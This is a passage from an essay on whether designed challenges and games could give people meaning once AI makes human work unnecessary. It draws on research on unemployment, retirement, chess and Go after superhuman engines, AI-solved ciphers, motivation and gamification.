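This would be fairly good news for a society that relied mainly on games for meaning, because if the combination were dangerous, giving people wonderful challenges and little else would be close to the worst possible policy. If frustration does most of the harm, it matters more whether people are lonely, controlled or humiliated in the rest of their lives. A world without bosses and exams might have less control and humiliation than ours, although people could still be lonely.

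Games do not reliably make up for a bad life. In a survey for his thesis, Ballou found that some players managed to compensate for frustrated needs by playing, but others did not. So a society could not count on games to help people whose families or friendships had failed them.

All these studies also measure harm that depends partly on having other obligations. For example, one statement on the Belgian questionnaire is that gaming has led to disadvantages such as bad grades or a warning at work. If AI made human effort unnecessary, nobody could lose a job by playing too much. But a woman who spent ten hours a day on a climbing wall might still neglect her daughter, or keep climbing long after she wanted to stop.

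### People who already live without jobs

Nobody has lived in a world where human effort is unnecessary, so the nearest evidence comes from people who do not work or do not need to. Researchers at Google DeepMind collected much of it in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, which covers unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and citizens of the Gulf states, among others.

Unemployment makes people less satisfied with their lives, and lost income explains only part of the drop. Yet some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs. Many people do not enjoy work, and those without it have more time for things they do enjoy. So free time can keep people's mood up even while they judge that their lives are going badly, roughly as critics of a life of games would expect.

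The psychologist Marie Jahoda thought that people who lose their jobs also lose five things besides pay: a structure for their time, social contact, status, regular activity and a share in some collective purpose. In an Australian study of unemployed people, money worries best predicted how they felt. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not.

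Designed challenges could supply some of this. A football league gives people fixtures to plan their weeks around, and a choir preparing a requiem has a purpose no singer could achieve alone. Whether designed challenges could supply status is more doubtful. A good player can earn the respect of other players, but today that does little for an unemployed man's standing when his neighbor asks what he does.

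Retirees show that people can live well without jobs. In large American surveys, over 90 percent of retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found that about 70 percent felt much the same as before, about a quarter felt worse and then recovered, and the rest felt better. No group got permanently worse, although the study left out people who died within about eight years of retiring.

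What retirees do with their time seems to matter. The reviewers link hobbies to better mental health and less depression, and physical hobbies in particular to healthier aging. They report that volunteering can improve health, life satisfaction and people's sense of purpose. An hour a week is enough for a measurable benefit, and more than two hours adds little. The benefit is greater for volunteers who feel appreciated. Healthy, cheerful people are more likely to volunteer, which may explain some of the apparent benefit. Still, the activity most clearly tied to purpose is the one that helps other people, which suggests that helping may be part of what gives people purpose.

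Comparisons between countries with different pension rules indicate that retiring early also causes a decline in memory and other mental abilities, perhaps because people stop using them. Hard games might reduce this decline by giving people a reason to keep thinking.

### Why choice matters

Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel that they were forced out of work, for example by illness or a layoff. They are less content than other retirees, and their well-being falls much as it does for unemployed people. One study found a similar pattern among mothers: those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than those who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home.

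Self-determination theory would explain this by the need for autonomy. Two retired men may spend identical days in the garden, but only one of them chose to retire. Some of the difference may also come from how people describe their retirement, since an unhappy retiree is probably more likely to say he was forced out. The studies controlled for factors such as health and income, but they could hardly control for this bias in reporting.

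Choice is also only part of the explanation. German researchers followed unemployed people as they reached retirement age and became pensioners. Their incomes and routines hardly changed, and they had not found the jobs they were looking for, but nobody expected them to work any more, and they became considerably more satisfied with their lives.

Lottery winners have the most freedom to stop working, yet in Swedish and American studies, between 85 and 89 percent of them continued. Many used the money to work shorter hours or take long holidays. They may have stayed because they would be miserable without useful work, because they liked their colleagues, or because their friends were all at work on weekdays.

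People can be happy in jobs that their government guarantees, as the Gulf states show. Until oil prices crashed in 2014, these states gave many citizens secure, well-paid jobs with light workloads, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones. A government might copy this policy to keep redundant people occupied. But because the jobs paid well, they are a poor test of whether the work itself benefited people, and the employees weren't asked to treat it as a game.

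### What workers say they would miss

For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 8,234 working adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit their jobs. The offers started at 60 percent of their current salary and rose in steps to 120 percent. About three quarters would have quit for their full salary or less, while a fifth would not have quit even for 120 percent.

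Someone who turns down 100 percent of her pay to leave earns no more by staying, so she is in effect working for nothing. At 120 percent, she is in effect paying to work. This also explains why lottery winners can seem so much more attached to their jobs than the people in this survey. A lottery winner keeps her prize whether or not she works, so her salary still adds to her income.

Some people may have refused because they did not trust the guarantee or because they expected a pay rise. Jacobs doubts that pay rises explain much, because the youngest workers, who can expect the most pay rises, were the most willing to leave. But the answers are hypothetical, and the Indian sample, where refusals were most common, is mostly educated people in cities.

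Jacobs also grouped workers by what they valued most in their jobs and asked how they would spend their time if they lost their jobs and received a basic income. They could choose more than one activity. The figures are percentages.

| Valued most in a job | Share of workers sorted | Would refuse 120% of salary to quit | Would volunteer or care for someone | Would look for paid work or start a business |
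|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 26 | 14 | 46 | 39 |
| Purpose, learning and contribution | 33 | 23 | 57 | 46 |
| Belonging and company | 23 | 17 | 51 | 46 |
| Status | 17 | 17 | 45 | 55 |

Of the workers who cared most about pay, 79 percent would choose rest, hobbies or travel. They are the most likely to enjoy a life of games. People who work for companionship could find it in a club or a team, and those who work for status could compete for it, though only a few can rank at the top.

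Whether the benefit would carry over is hardest to judge for the largest group. Jacobs puts people in this group if they care most about a sense of purpose, learning new skills and contributing to society, based on the average of the three. A designed challenge can teach someone new skills indefinitely and may give her a sense of purpose, but by definition nobody needs the result. A very good simulator could satisfy a nurse who loves getting better at difficult procedures, but not one who loves sending patients home, and both would be in this group. The survey does not show how many people have each motive.

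### Living among people who work

Everyone in this research lives in a society where most adults have jobs or have had them. This probably makes life without work look worse than it would be if nobody worked and nobody had to explain being jobless. Unemployment does more damage in countries where people are strongly expected to work. In Britain, it hurts people less when their partners, the other adults in their household or many people in their region are also out of work, even though high local unemployment makes it harder to find a new job.

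Evidence from retirees may mislead in the other direction. Many people see retirement as a reward for decades of work, but a generation that had never worked could not see its leisure that way. Retirees can also look back on what they did. A retired engineer who plays cards all week still drives over bridges she designed, and she may need less from the games than someone who has never built anything.

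The findings about choice apply most clearly to the transition that worries Scripter, when people lose their work against their will. Later generations would have no choice either, but people rarely feel deprived of an option that nobody around them has. Hardly anyone today, for example, resents being unable to make a living as a lamplighter.

Volunteering is the most serious problem for the comparison because it seems to do more for people's sense of purpose than hobbies do, and volunteers are useful. A retired man who drives patients to the hospital knows that without him, someone would have to take three buses. Volunteers benefit more if they feel appreciated, but the research does not show whether they need to be useful or only need to be thanked. Researchers could test this by thanking two groups of volunteers equally warmly and telling only one group that a machine would have done the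 job just as well. If both groups benefited equally, a designed challenge with a grateful audience might be a good substitute for volunteering.

Until someone does this, the evidence supports different conclusions for the two degrees of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, people would still have useful things to do for one another. An hour or two of this a week might be enough, and games could fill much of the remaining time. Under deep redundancy, the hospital would have its own cars, so on Tuesdays the man could be useful only to a patient who specifically wanted his company.

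## What happens to a challenge when a machine does it better

People who relied on designed challenges for meaning would know that a machine could easily meet the same challenges. Chess players have known this since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Go players have known it since 2016. In autumn 2026, people who broke old ciphers, rebuilt video game code or proved theorems were finding out what this was like, and many felt they had lost something.

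### Chess after Deep Blue

A free program on a phone now plays chess far better than any human, and chess is more popular than ever. Chess.com grew from 100 million to 250 million members in about three years (*Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, 2026). *State of Chess* (2026) reports that people played 23,035,551 games on the site on February 17, 2026, excluding games against computers. These players chose human opponents even though a much stronger computer opponent was always available.

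The world title still matters too. Euronews' *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026) covered the match in November 2026 as international news, though a chess program on a phone would beat either player. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) describes how the official broadcast even used the machines' superiority, with AI features that predict moves and estimate each player's chances of winning. With their help, an amateur who couldn't judge the position herself can see that the champion has just made a mistake, and wait to find out whether his opponent will notice.

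Chess programs, which players call engines, have changed professional chess a good deal. Grandmasters prepare their openings with an engine and memorize the moves it recommends, sometimes twenty or more in a row. All twelve classical games of the 2018 title match were draws, and many fans blamed computer preparation, although six of the fourteen games in the 2023 match had a winner. Magnus Carlsen, who won in 2018, later gave up the title because he did not want to play another match. He now promotes freestyle chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, making memorized openings useless. But he has also credited AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with improving his style.

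The rules ban engines during play, but players still study with them. Nobody could enforce a ban on that, and a player who refused to do it would lose to those who did.

### Go and Lee Sedol

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one. Professionals soon began to study with similar programs and took up opening moves that their teachers had called mistakes. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to judge the quality of the moves, which had changed little for decades and then rose after AI overtook people. Players also tried new moves more often. Some of the improvement must come from memorization, as in chess, but the findings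 suggest that AI did not demoralize the profession.

Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not be the whole explanation, but it is the one he gave, and it is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding. Lee had grown up thinking of Go as an art in which the best human players came closest to the truth. The rules did not change in 2016, and he could still beat nearly everyone alive, but he could no longer think of his games that way.

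It is harder to judge whether Go as a whole has done as well as chess. The International Go Federation's estimate of about 20 million active players dates from 2016. In 2024, Myongji University in South Korea decided to close its department of Go studies, partly because fewer people were playing. South Korea has fewer young people than it used to, and they have many other games to choose from, so the decline may have little to do with AlphaGo.

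### How officials catch players who use engines

A rule against engines does little good unless players can trust one another to keep it. At major chess tournaments, officials ban phones, scan players with metal detectors and often delay the broadcast of moves so that an accomplice cannot consult an engine in time. In 2019, the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted to using a phone in the toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE, the international chess federation, took away his title and banned him for six years.

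Online chess sites rely largely on statistics to catch cheats. They compare a player's moves with an engine's choices and with the moves that people of her strength normally find. Honest players sometimes have brilliant days, so the test has to be set to flag honest play extremely rarely. If it wrongly flagged one honest performance in ten thousand, a day with 23 million games and two players in each would produce about 4,600 false accusations. A site therefore needs a suspicious pattern over many games before it can fairly ban anyone, and the cheat keeps playing in the meantime. For prize events with titled players, Chess.com also uses Proctor, a program that monitors the player's computer.

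Statistical cheat detection works worst against the best players. A club player who finds forty perfect moves in a row stands out, but a grandmaster might need only one hint from a computer, at the right moment, to win. In 2022, Magnus Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, whom he later accused of cheating. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person, and nobody has produced proof that he did. The affair still damaged chess, because a surprising win gets less admiration when players can't rule out cheating.

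### Running and the rules on equipment

Running is the easiest case, because vehicles never threatened it. More than 1.1 million people applied to run the 2026 London Marathon, even though a train could cover the distance faster. Organizers do have to keep vehicles out of the race, however. At the 1904 Olympics in St. Louis, Fred Lorz covered about eleven miles of the marathon in a car and then ran into the stadium ahead of everyone else. Officials disqualified him. Big races now use electronic chips to record each runner's time at points along the course, which makes this kind of cheating much harder.

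The difficult decisions in sport concern machines that help an athlete without replacing her. Swimmers broke 43 world records at the 2009 world championships, many of them in full-length polyurethane suits that increased buoyancy. The sport's governing body banned the suits from January 2010. In 2020, World Athletics limited the soles of road-running shoes to 40 millimeters and allowed only one stiff plate inside. Cycling officials scan bicycles for hidden motors, and in 2016 they found one in a bicycle prepared for a Belgian rider at the cyclo-cross world championships.

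No principle makes 40 millimeters of shoe foam the right limit for running rather than 50. The limit only has to leave enough of the result to the runner, and everyone in the race has to follow the same one. Suits's definition of a game explains why some means must be forbidden, but an institution has to decide which ones and be ready to update the rules when shoes improve.

Running also differs from Go in its history. Runners never had to stop believing that people were the fastest things on the road, because horses were faster long before there were cars. Lee Sedol had already reached the top of Go when he learned that a machine could play better. A girl who takes up Go today is in the runner's position, because she has never known a world where the best player was human. If the harm comes from seeing machines overtake people, much of it should fall on one generation, as Scripter expects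 with work.

### Three losses in autumn 2026

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. He said in October that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used an OpenAI model to solve one of the ciphers, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period.

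Tomokiyo was excited that the old problems had solutions, but he had "mixed feelings" because AI seemed to have found them so easily. Another code-breaker told him, "I feel useless." They had lost the satisfaction of being the first to crack a cipher, and perhaps the belief that these ciphers were as hard as they had seemed. But Church, who had not spent years acquiring a skill that the machine made unnecessary, felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement" at the result.

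Historians have no reason for mixed feelings, because they want to know what the letters say. In Suits's story of two travelers, they are like Smith, who wants to hear a concert and would gladly take a shorter road. The hobbyists were more like Jones, who is in a race, but they had no rule against the shorter road and had taken the long one because there was no other.

Decompilation reconstructs a program's source code from the finished program. Some hobbyists do it to move old video games to new machines or to modify them, and others do it just for the challenge. A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev tracked their progress until its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced on October 15 that it was shutting down. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that Encounter accepted that AI could speed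 up the work considerably with the right guidance, but complained that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken".

The volunteers had needed one another because a project required people with different skills, but now one person with an AI subscription could manage alone. Some outsiders copied unfinished projects, had an AI complete them and contributed little or nothing back. Encounter could no longer tell which projects people were leading and which AI was doing. The site's progress bars had encouraged volunteers when even a tiny advance took hours of work, but Encounter thought the bars had since turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game".

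Decompilation has not ended. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports that the site closed its public index, which had existed only since 2024. Still, McClure's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (2026) reports that some communities have given up altogether. People are also partly to blame. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the complaint that "bad actors" were abusing open projects, which they could have done more slowly without AI.

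The mathematicians' case is the largest and the most disputed. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, signed a declaration on September 11, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that mathematicians valued solutions because a person who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI can produce the solution without anyone going through this process.

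They describe losses they fear, not losses that have already happened. They fear for the training of students, who develop by working on suitable problems, and for the chain of people who pass ideas on. They also complain that hurried announcements fail to credit earlier work, and none of these concerns is about wanting to win.

For some mathematicians, though, winning matters a lot. Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in July, told Quanta Magazine that beauty is there when one steps back, but up close "you just want to win". He predicts in the magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that within two years AI will do mathematics better than mathematicians. He has stopped taking graduate students and thinks many people who mainly enjoy solving problems may not want to continue. His position is close to Lee Sedol's.

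Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, refused to sign because the declaration implied that such people had the wrong attitude. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) places mathematicians on a spectrum from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. Gowers agrees with the signatories that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers and understood that topic much better when he met it later.

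Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other replies. Levent Doğan points out that universities rewarded mathematicians for output long before AI arrived, so it would be odd to blame machines for producing it efficiently. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge but is now done by GPS, without anyone mourning the loss. The comparison works less well for people who loved navigating than for sailors who just wanted to know where they were, though people who love it can still take a sextant to sea and leave the GPS off.

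### Why some challenges survived

The sextant example suggests that a challenge survives a better machine if its rules specify how it must be done, others can tell when someone breaks them, and the players care about more than the answer. Tournament chess, Go and running meet all three conditions reasonably well. Cipher-breaking and decompilation had no rules about how to find a solution, and a correct solution does not show whether a person or a machine found it. Research mathematics has no such rules either, although individuals can adopt their own. For example, a mathematician quoted by the University of Edinburgh thinks about mathematical ideas without AI and mostly avoids reading AI-written text.

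In all three damaged cases, the difficulty came from the world rather than from a rule. The ciphers were hard because nobody had a good enough tool, whereas chess is hard because players agree to choose their moves without help. An invention can make chess easier only if the players allow its use.

But some cases do not fit, such as correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, so its rules hardly restrict the means. People still play, though nearly all games between the top players now end in draws. They compete to get slightly more out of a machine than their opponents do. So a challenge can continue in some form without fixed means, but it becomes a different challenge, and probably not one that would suit many people.

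Casual online chess is booming even though sites certainly miss some cheats. Detection seems to matter more when more depends on the result. Someone who uses an engine to beat a stranger in a five-minute game gains almost nothing, and the stranger loses only five minutes. A woman doing a crossword alone needs no detection, because she would be cheating only herself. When prizes, rankings or credit for a discovery are at stake, cheating is tempting and people need to be able to trust the result.

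The ciphers raise a more serious problem, because an unsolved cipher can be solved for the first time only once. Suppose that every hobbyist on Tomokiyo's site had kept a promise to use only pencil and paper, and had loved the work more than the answers. Church, who was not bound by their rule, could still have solved the Napoleonic letter, and it would have come off the list. Chess doesn't have this problem, because two people can still play a new game after an engine has played a perfect one.

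The explanation therefore needs a fourth condition: the machine's success has to leave the challenge there for people to meet.

| Challenge | Rules fix the means | Others can detect breaches | Players want more than the answer | Still there after a machine succeeds | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament chess and Go | Yes, during play | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Chess thrives, Go is less clear |
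| Casual online chess | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Growing fast |
| Correspondence chess with engines | Hardly | Little to detect | Yes | Yes | Survives, mostly with draws |
| Running | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Very popular |
| Historical ciphers | No | Hardly | Hobbyists do | Not for the first solver | Most of one major list solved |
| Decompilation | No | Hardly | Some do | Only for people who ignore the finished code | Some communities closed |
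| Research mathematics | No | Hardly | Many do | For understanding, but not for being first | Mathematicians divided |

Competition mathematics is a good comparison because it meets all four conditions. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students solve problems by hand in a supervised room. The setters already know the answers, so nobody is waiting for the contestants to find them, and there are new problems every year. AI can now solve such problems too, but that is no more reason for contestants to quit than cars are for runners. The best players can still outgrow a challenge that AI doesn't threaten. Tsimerman won a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2003 and got a perfect score in 2004. He then stopped competing because he had nothing left to win, and he came to love the freedom of long research projects.

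Gowers's story shows how much of mathematics would remain for people who want to understand it. He learned from attempting the case of cubes even though Euler had proved it more than two hundred years earlier. It may have helped that Gowers didn't know about the proof. Someone who knows a proof exists is like Suits's scientist Seeker, who has to ignore the computers that hold every answer. Whether such a person can still enjoy the search probably depends on why they began it.

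A rival explanation, which has some merit, is that chess, Go and races survive because they are contests between people. Chess players care which of them wins, so it doesn't matter that a machine could beat both, whereas a code-breaker's opponent is the cipher. This may also explain why the decompilers missed one another so much. But plenty of people run alone, and the sextant sailor has no opponent either. Their challenges survive because they can be repeated and because the person decides what counts as doing them.

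The four conditions don't guarantee that a particular player will be content. Go meets all of them, and Lee Sedol still left. He cared about more than the answer, but that included being the best, which no rule could protect. The conditions explain whether a practice continues, and a person can lose her own reasons for taking part even while it thrives.

The evidence is also lopsided, because chess has had 29 years to adjust, while the code-breakers and decompilers were speaking within weeks of their loss. They may still invent new versions of their hobbies with rules about tools, as Carlsen's freestyle players have done with openings. An AI could write the code-breakers new ciphers every day, as hard as they liked, but those ciphers would not contain the position of Napoleon's troops. For some code-breakers, a large part of the appeal was that a real person had hidden a real secret.

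### What participation figures cannot show

The figures for chess show that a better machine need not drive people away, but it is easy to read too much into them. The 250 million members are registered accounts. *The Board Report* (2026) gives 9.7 million daily active users for the first quarter of 2026, about 4 percent of that total, and 14.9 million new accounts in the same three months. Many people evidently sign up and rarely come back. European law requires a better measure, and *Compliance With The European Union Digital Services Act* (2026) gives Chess.com's count of the people in the EU who used its platforms, whether or not they had registered.

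The growth also had causes unrelated to machines. Chess.com mentions India's enthusiasm for Gukesh Dommaraju, who became the youngest world champion in 2024, and a Netflix documentary about Judit Polgar, the strongest woman ever to play the game. Without engines, chess might have grown less, because fewer people could have followed the broadcasts, or it might have grown more, and there is no way to test which.

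Above all, a game can be popular without giving anyone's life meaning. The total of 23 million games a day would include both a retired teacher's weekly match with her oldest friend and one of a commuter's many bad-tempered losses. Nearly all players also have jobs, families or school, and hardly any rely on chess for their sense of purpose. Professionals come closest, but there are too few of them to affect the total.

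The number of projects in a hobby can rise even as the hobby gets worse for the people who loved it. Koebler describes a surge of decompilation projects on Reddit in the same weeks that decomp.dev closed, so by that measure the hobby looked healthier than ever. Counts can also miss an activity altogether. Tomokiyo's community of code-breakers is so small that it would hardly show up in a national survey of leisure, however much the ciphers had meant to its members.

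## Whether it matters who sets the goal

An AI that wrote new ciphers for the code-breakers would also decide how they spent their days. Under self-determination theory, this is not a loss in itself, because a person can act autonomously on someone else's goal if she endorses it. Whether she endorses it may depend on who set it, how they presented it and whether she can change it.

### Running under four hours

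People can care a great deal about goals they know to be arbitrary. A marathon runner who finishes in 3:59 has hardly done better than one who finishes in 4:01, and neither will win anything. Yet Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined 9,524,071 finishing times, mostly from American races, and found that they cluster just before round numbers. If runners cared only about going as fast as they could, the number finishing in each minute would rise and fall smoothly. Instead, 92,970 runners finished in the last minute before four hours and 71,682 in the minute after. The gap was proportionally larger at three hours, with 51.4 percent more finishers in the minute before than in the minute after. It was smaller at the half-hour marks and smaller again at most ten-minute marks.

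Outside rewards explain little of this. In 2013, only 40 of the Chicago Marathon's 39,122 finishers won prize money. Some runners need a particular time to enter the Boston Marathon, but three hours was not a qualifying time when most of these people ran. Official pacesetters don't explain the pattern either, because it also appears in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no pacesetters.

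Runners aim for a round-number time partly by pacing themselves from the start, but they also try harder near the end. Most slow down over the last 2.195 kilometers of a marathon. Those on course for about four hours slowed by 6 to 8 percent, compared with 8 to 11 percent for those on course for a somewhat faster or slower time. Allen and colleagues also looked at runners who at halfway were on course to beat a round number by at least 15 minutes, and so were presumably aiming for a faster time. Those who fell back still finished just under that round number more often than expected, though the effect was small.

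This is encouraging for designed challenges. A runner can lose one goal, adopt another mid-race, and push through the most painful part to reach it, even though nobody needs her to.

However, the finishing times measure effort, not whether the goal made the race more worthwhile. In a survey that Allen and colleagues cite, 86 percent of marathon runners had a time goal, but only about a quarter beat it. Related research found that runners' satisfaction rises sharply when they reach the goal, and that missing it by a minute lowers satisfaction more than beating it by a minute raises it. So setting their own targets can also make people unhappy.

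It is also debatable how far these runners set their own goals. They chose to aim for four hours, but they did not invent the target. Four hours is a round number only because people divide the day into hours, and it may appeal to them partly because it impresses other runners. The goal is a runner's own because she picked it from the targets her sport offered and can drop it at the thirtieth kilometer if her knee hurts. If that is enough, a goal from a coach or an AI could become her own in much the same way.

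### How an outside goal becomes one's own

Psychologists who use self-determination theory call this process internalization and divide it into stages. Suppose a girl swims at six every morning because her father takes away her phone if she refuses (external regulation). A year later her father has stopped insisting, but she feels guilty whenever she stays in bed, so she has taken in the pressure without accepting the goal (introjection). Later still, she trains because she has decided that being a good swimmer matters to her (identification), and eventually swimming fits with her other values (integration). She need not enjoy swimming at any stage. Under the theory, she counts as autonomous once she identifies with the goal, even though it began as her father's.

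In *Facilitating Internalization* (1994), Edward Deci and colleagues tested what helps people come to value a task set by someone else. They gave students the dull task of pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen. The experimenters varied whether they gave a reason for the task, admitted that it might be boring, and spoke in terms of choice instead of telling the students what they had to do. Students who got at least two of these were more likely to carry on when they were free to stop, and those who carried on tended to say that they valued the task. Among the other students, those who carried on tended to value it less, as if they were pressuring themselves to continue.

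Research on performance led to a similar conclusion. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people do better with goals they have helped to set, so they designed experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988) reported that much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had presented assigned goals. Erez's had announced them curtly, whereas Latham's had explained them. An assigned goal that came with an explanation worked about as well as one that people had helped to choose.

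Sports psychologists call a coach autonomy-supportive if she routinely explains what a drill is for, offers choices within limits, listens to complaints and does not use guilt to get her way. A meta-analysis by Mossman, Slemp and colleagues (2022), *Autonomy Support in Sport and Exercise Settings*, found that athletes who saw their coaches this way also reported more need satisfaction, better motivation and higher well-being. Most of that research relies on surveys, and athletes who already love their sport may well think more kindly of their coaches.

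Trials are better evidence, though they tend to be small. In *Giving and Receiving Autonomy Support in a High-Stakes Sport Context* (2015), Cheon, Reeve and colleagues randomly assigned 33 coaches and 64 athletes preparing for the London Paralympics either to a program that trained the coaches in this style or to a control group. As the Games approached, the athletes' motivation declined in the control group but not in the other. The athletes with trained coaches also won more medals, although 64 people in different events are too few to support a firm conclusion about medals. Athletes in both groups had little say over their goal, which was to win at the Paralympics, so the difference in motivation came from how their coaches treated them.

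An AI could learn this manner and explain a drill as often as needed, but it might have few reasons to give for taking up the activity at all. It could tell a swimmer that practicing turns will save her half a second. If she asks why she should swim, a coach today can mention her health, a scholarship or the pride of her town. In a post-instrumental world, an honest AI could say only that she would probably find it absorbing and that her friends were doing it. That may be a good enough reason, but these studies did not test whether people internalize a goal when enjoyment and company are the only reasons they are given.

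### Rewards, points and badges

People who set goals for others often add a reward, and this can backfire. In the standard experiment, people first do something interesting, such as a puzzle, with or without a reward. The experimenter then leaves the room and secretly measures how long they continue when there is nothing more to gain. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of this general kind. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, and the examples are only illustrations.

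| What the person gets | Example | Effect on continuing by choice | Effect on self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for taking part | Five dollars for spending time on puzzles | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A reward for finishing | A dollar for each puzzle solved | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing well | A prize for beating most other people | −0.28 | No significant effect |
| Positive feedback | "You did very well at that" | 0.33 | 0.31 |

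An effect of −0.40 means that about two thirds of the people who got no reward later continued with the activity more than the average person who got a reward for taking part. Deci and colleagues had predicted this harm. According to their theory, a reward can reduce people's autonomy by making them feel they are acting for the reward, while praise adds to their sense of competence. Tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students.

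The main dissenters were Judy Cameron and David Pierce, whose 1994 meta-analysis had found that rewards do minimal harm to intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied the same year with *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, whose subtitle calls those effects a myth. But even they found harm when people expected a tangible reward for something they already liked and the reward had little to do with how well they did it. They found none when the reward depended on doing well, or when the task was boring and there was little interest to lose.

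Both sides would therefore advise against paying people to turn up to their favorite game, but they disagree about prizes for winning. Most of these experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about someone who competes for trophies for thirty years and plainly still loves tennis.

Money would be a weak incentive in a world of abundance, so designers would be more likely to use points, badges and rankings. Adding such features to something that is not a game is called gamification. A meta-analysis of studies in education (Li, Hew and Du, 2024) found that gamification raised students' intrinsic motivation by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also increased their sense of autonomy and relatedness, but had minimal effect on their sense of competence. So points do not generally ruin people's interest, although the experiments on rewards might suggest they would. It is odd,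 though, that a system for telling people how well they are doing adds so little to their sense of competence.

Results vary a great deal between studies. Mekler and colleagues (2017) had people write tags for images and found that points, levels and leaderboards led them to write more tags but didn't affect how much they enjoyed the work. Hanus and Fox (2015), in *Assessing the Effects of Gamification in the Classroom*, compared two university classes over a semester. The class with badges and a leaderboard became less motivated than the other and did worse in the final exam, though the students had not been randomly assigned. In Reactor's *Gaming, Metrics, and The Value of Ignoring Recipes* (2026), the novelist Ruthanna Emrys writes that she has seen gamification work very well when players valued both the goal and the process of reaching it. This would explain some of the variation, since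 a badge for tagging images doesn't give people a reason to care about the tags.

In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Jordan Etkin reports experiments in which measuring an activity made people do more of it but enjoy it less. People who wore a pedometer, for example, walked further but got less pleasure from walking, even though nobody had offered them a reward or told them how far to go.

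### When software sets the difficulty

A coach adjusts a training plan every week or so, but software can adjust a challenge after every attempt. This is called dynamic difficulty adjustment. A typical system repeatedly estimates the player's skill, predicts how likely she is to succeed at various tasks, and gives her one with the chance of success that the designer wants.

Chess ratings provide a simple way to do the arithmetic. If a player and a puzzle each have a rating, her predicted chance of solving it is

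1 / (1 + 10^((puzzle's rating − player's rating) / 400)).

Suppose her rating is 1500 and the designer wants her to solve three puzzles out of four. A puzzle rated 1500 would give her a 50 percent chance and one rated 1309 would give her 75 percent, so the program chooses the second. It then adjusts her rating by 32 points times the difference between the result (1 if she solves the puzzle, 0 if she fails) and the predicted 0.75. If she solves it, her rating rises by 8 points to 1508 and her next puzzle is rated 1317. If she fails, her rating drops by 24 points to 1476 and her next puzzle is rated 1285. Three successes cancel out one failure, so her rating stays the same as long as she solves three in four, and rises if she improves.

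This matches the challenge to her skill, but it also means she keeps failing a quarter of the time however good she becomes. If the program hides her rating, she may not notice that she is improving. A climber can return to a wall she couldn't climb last year, and a good program would likewise let players retry challenges they once failed.

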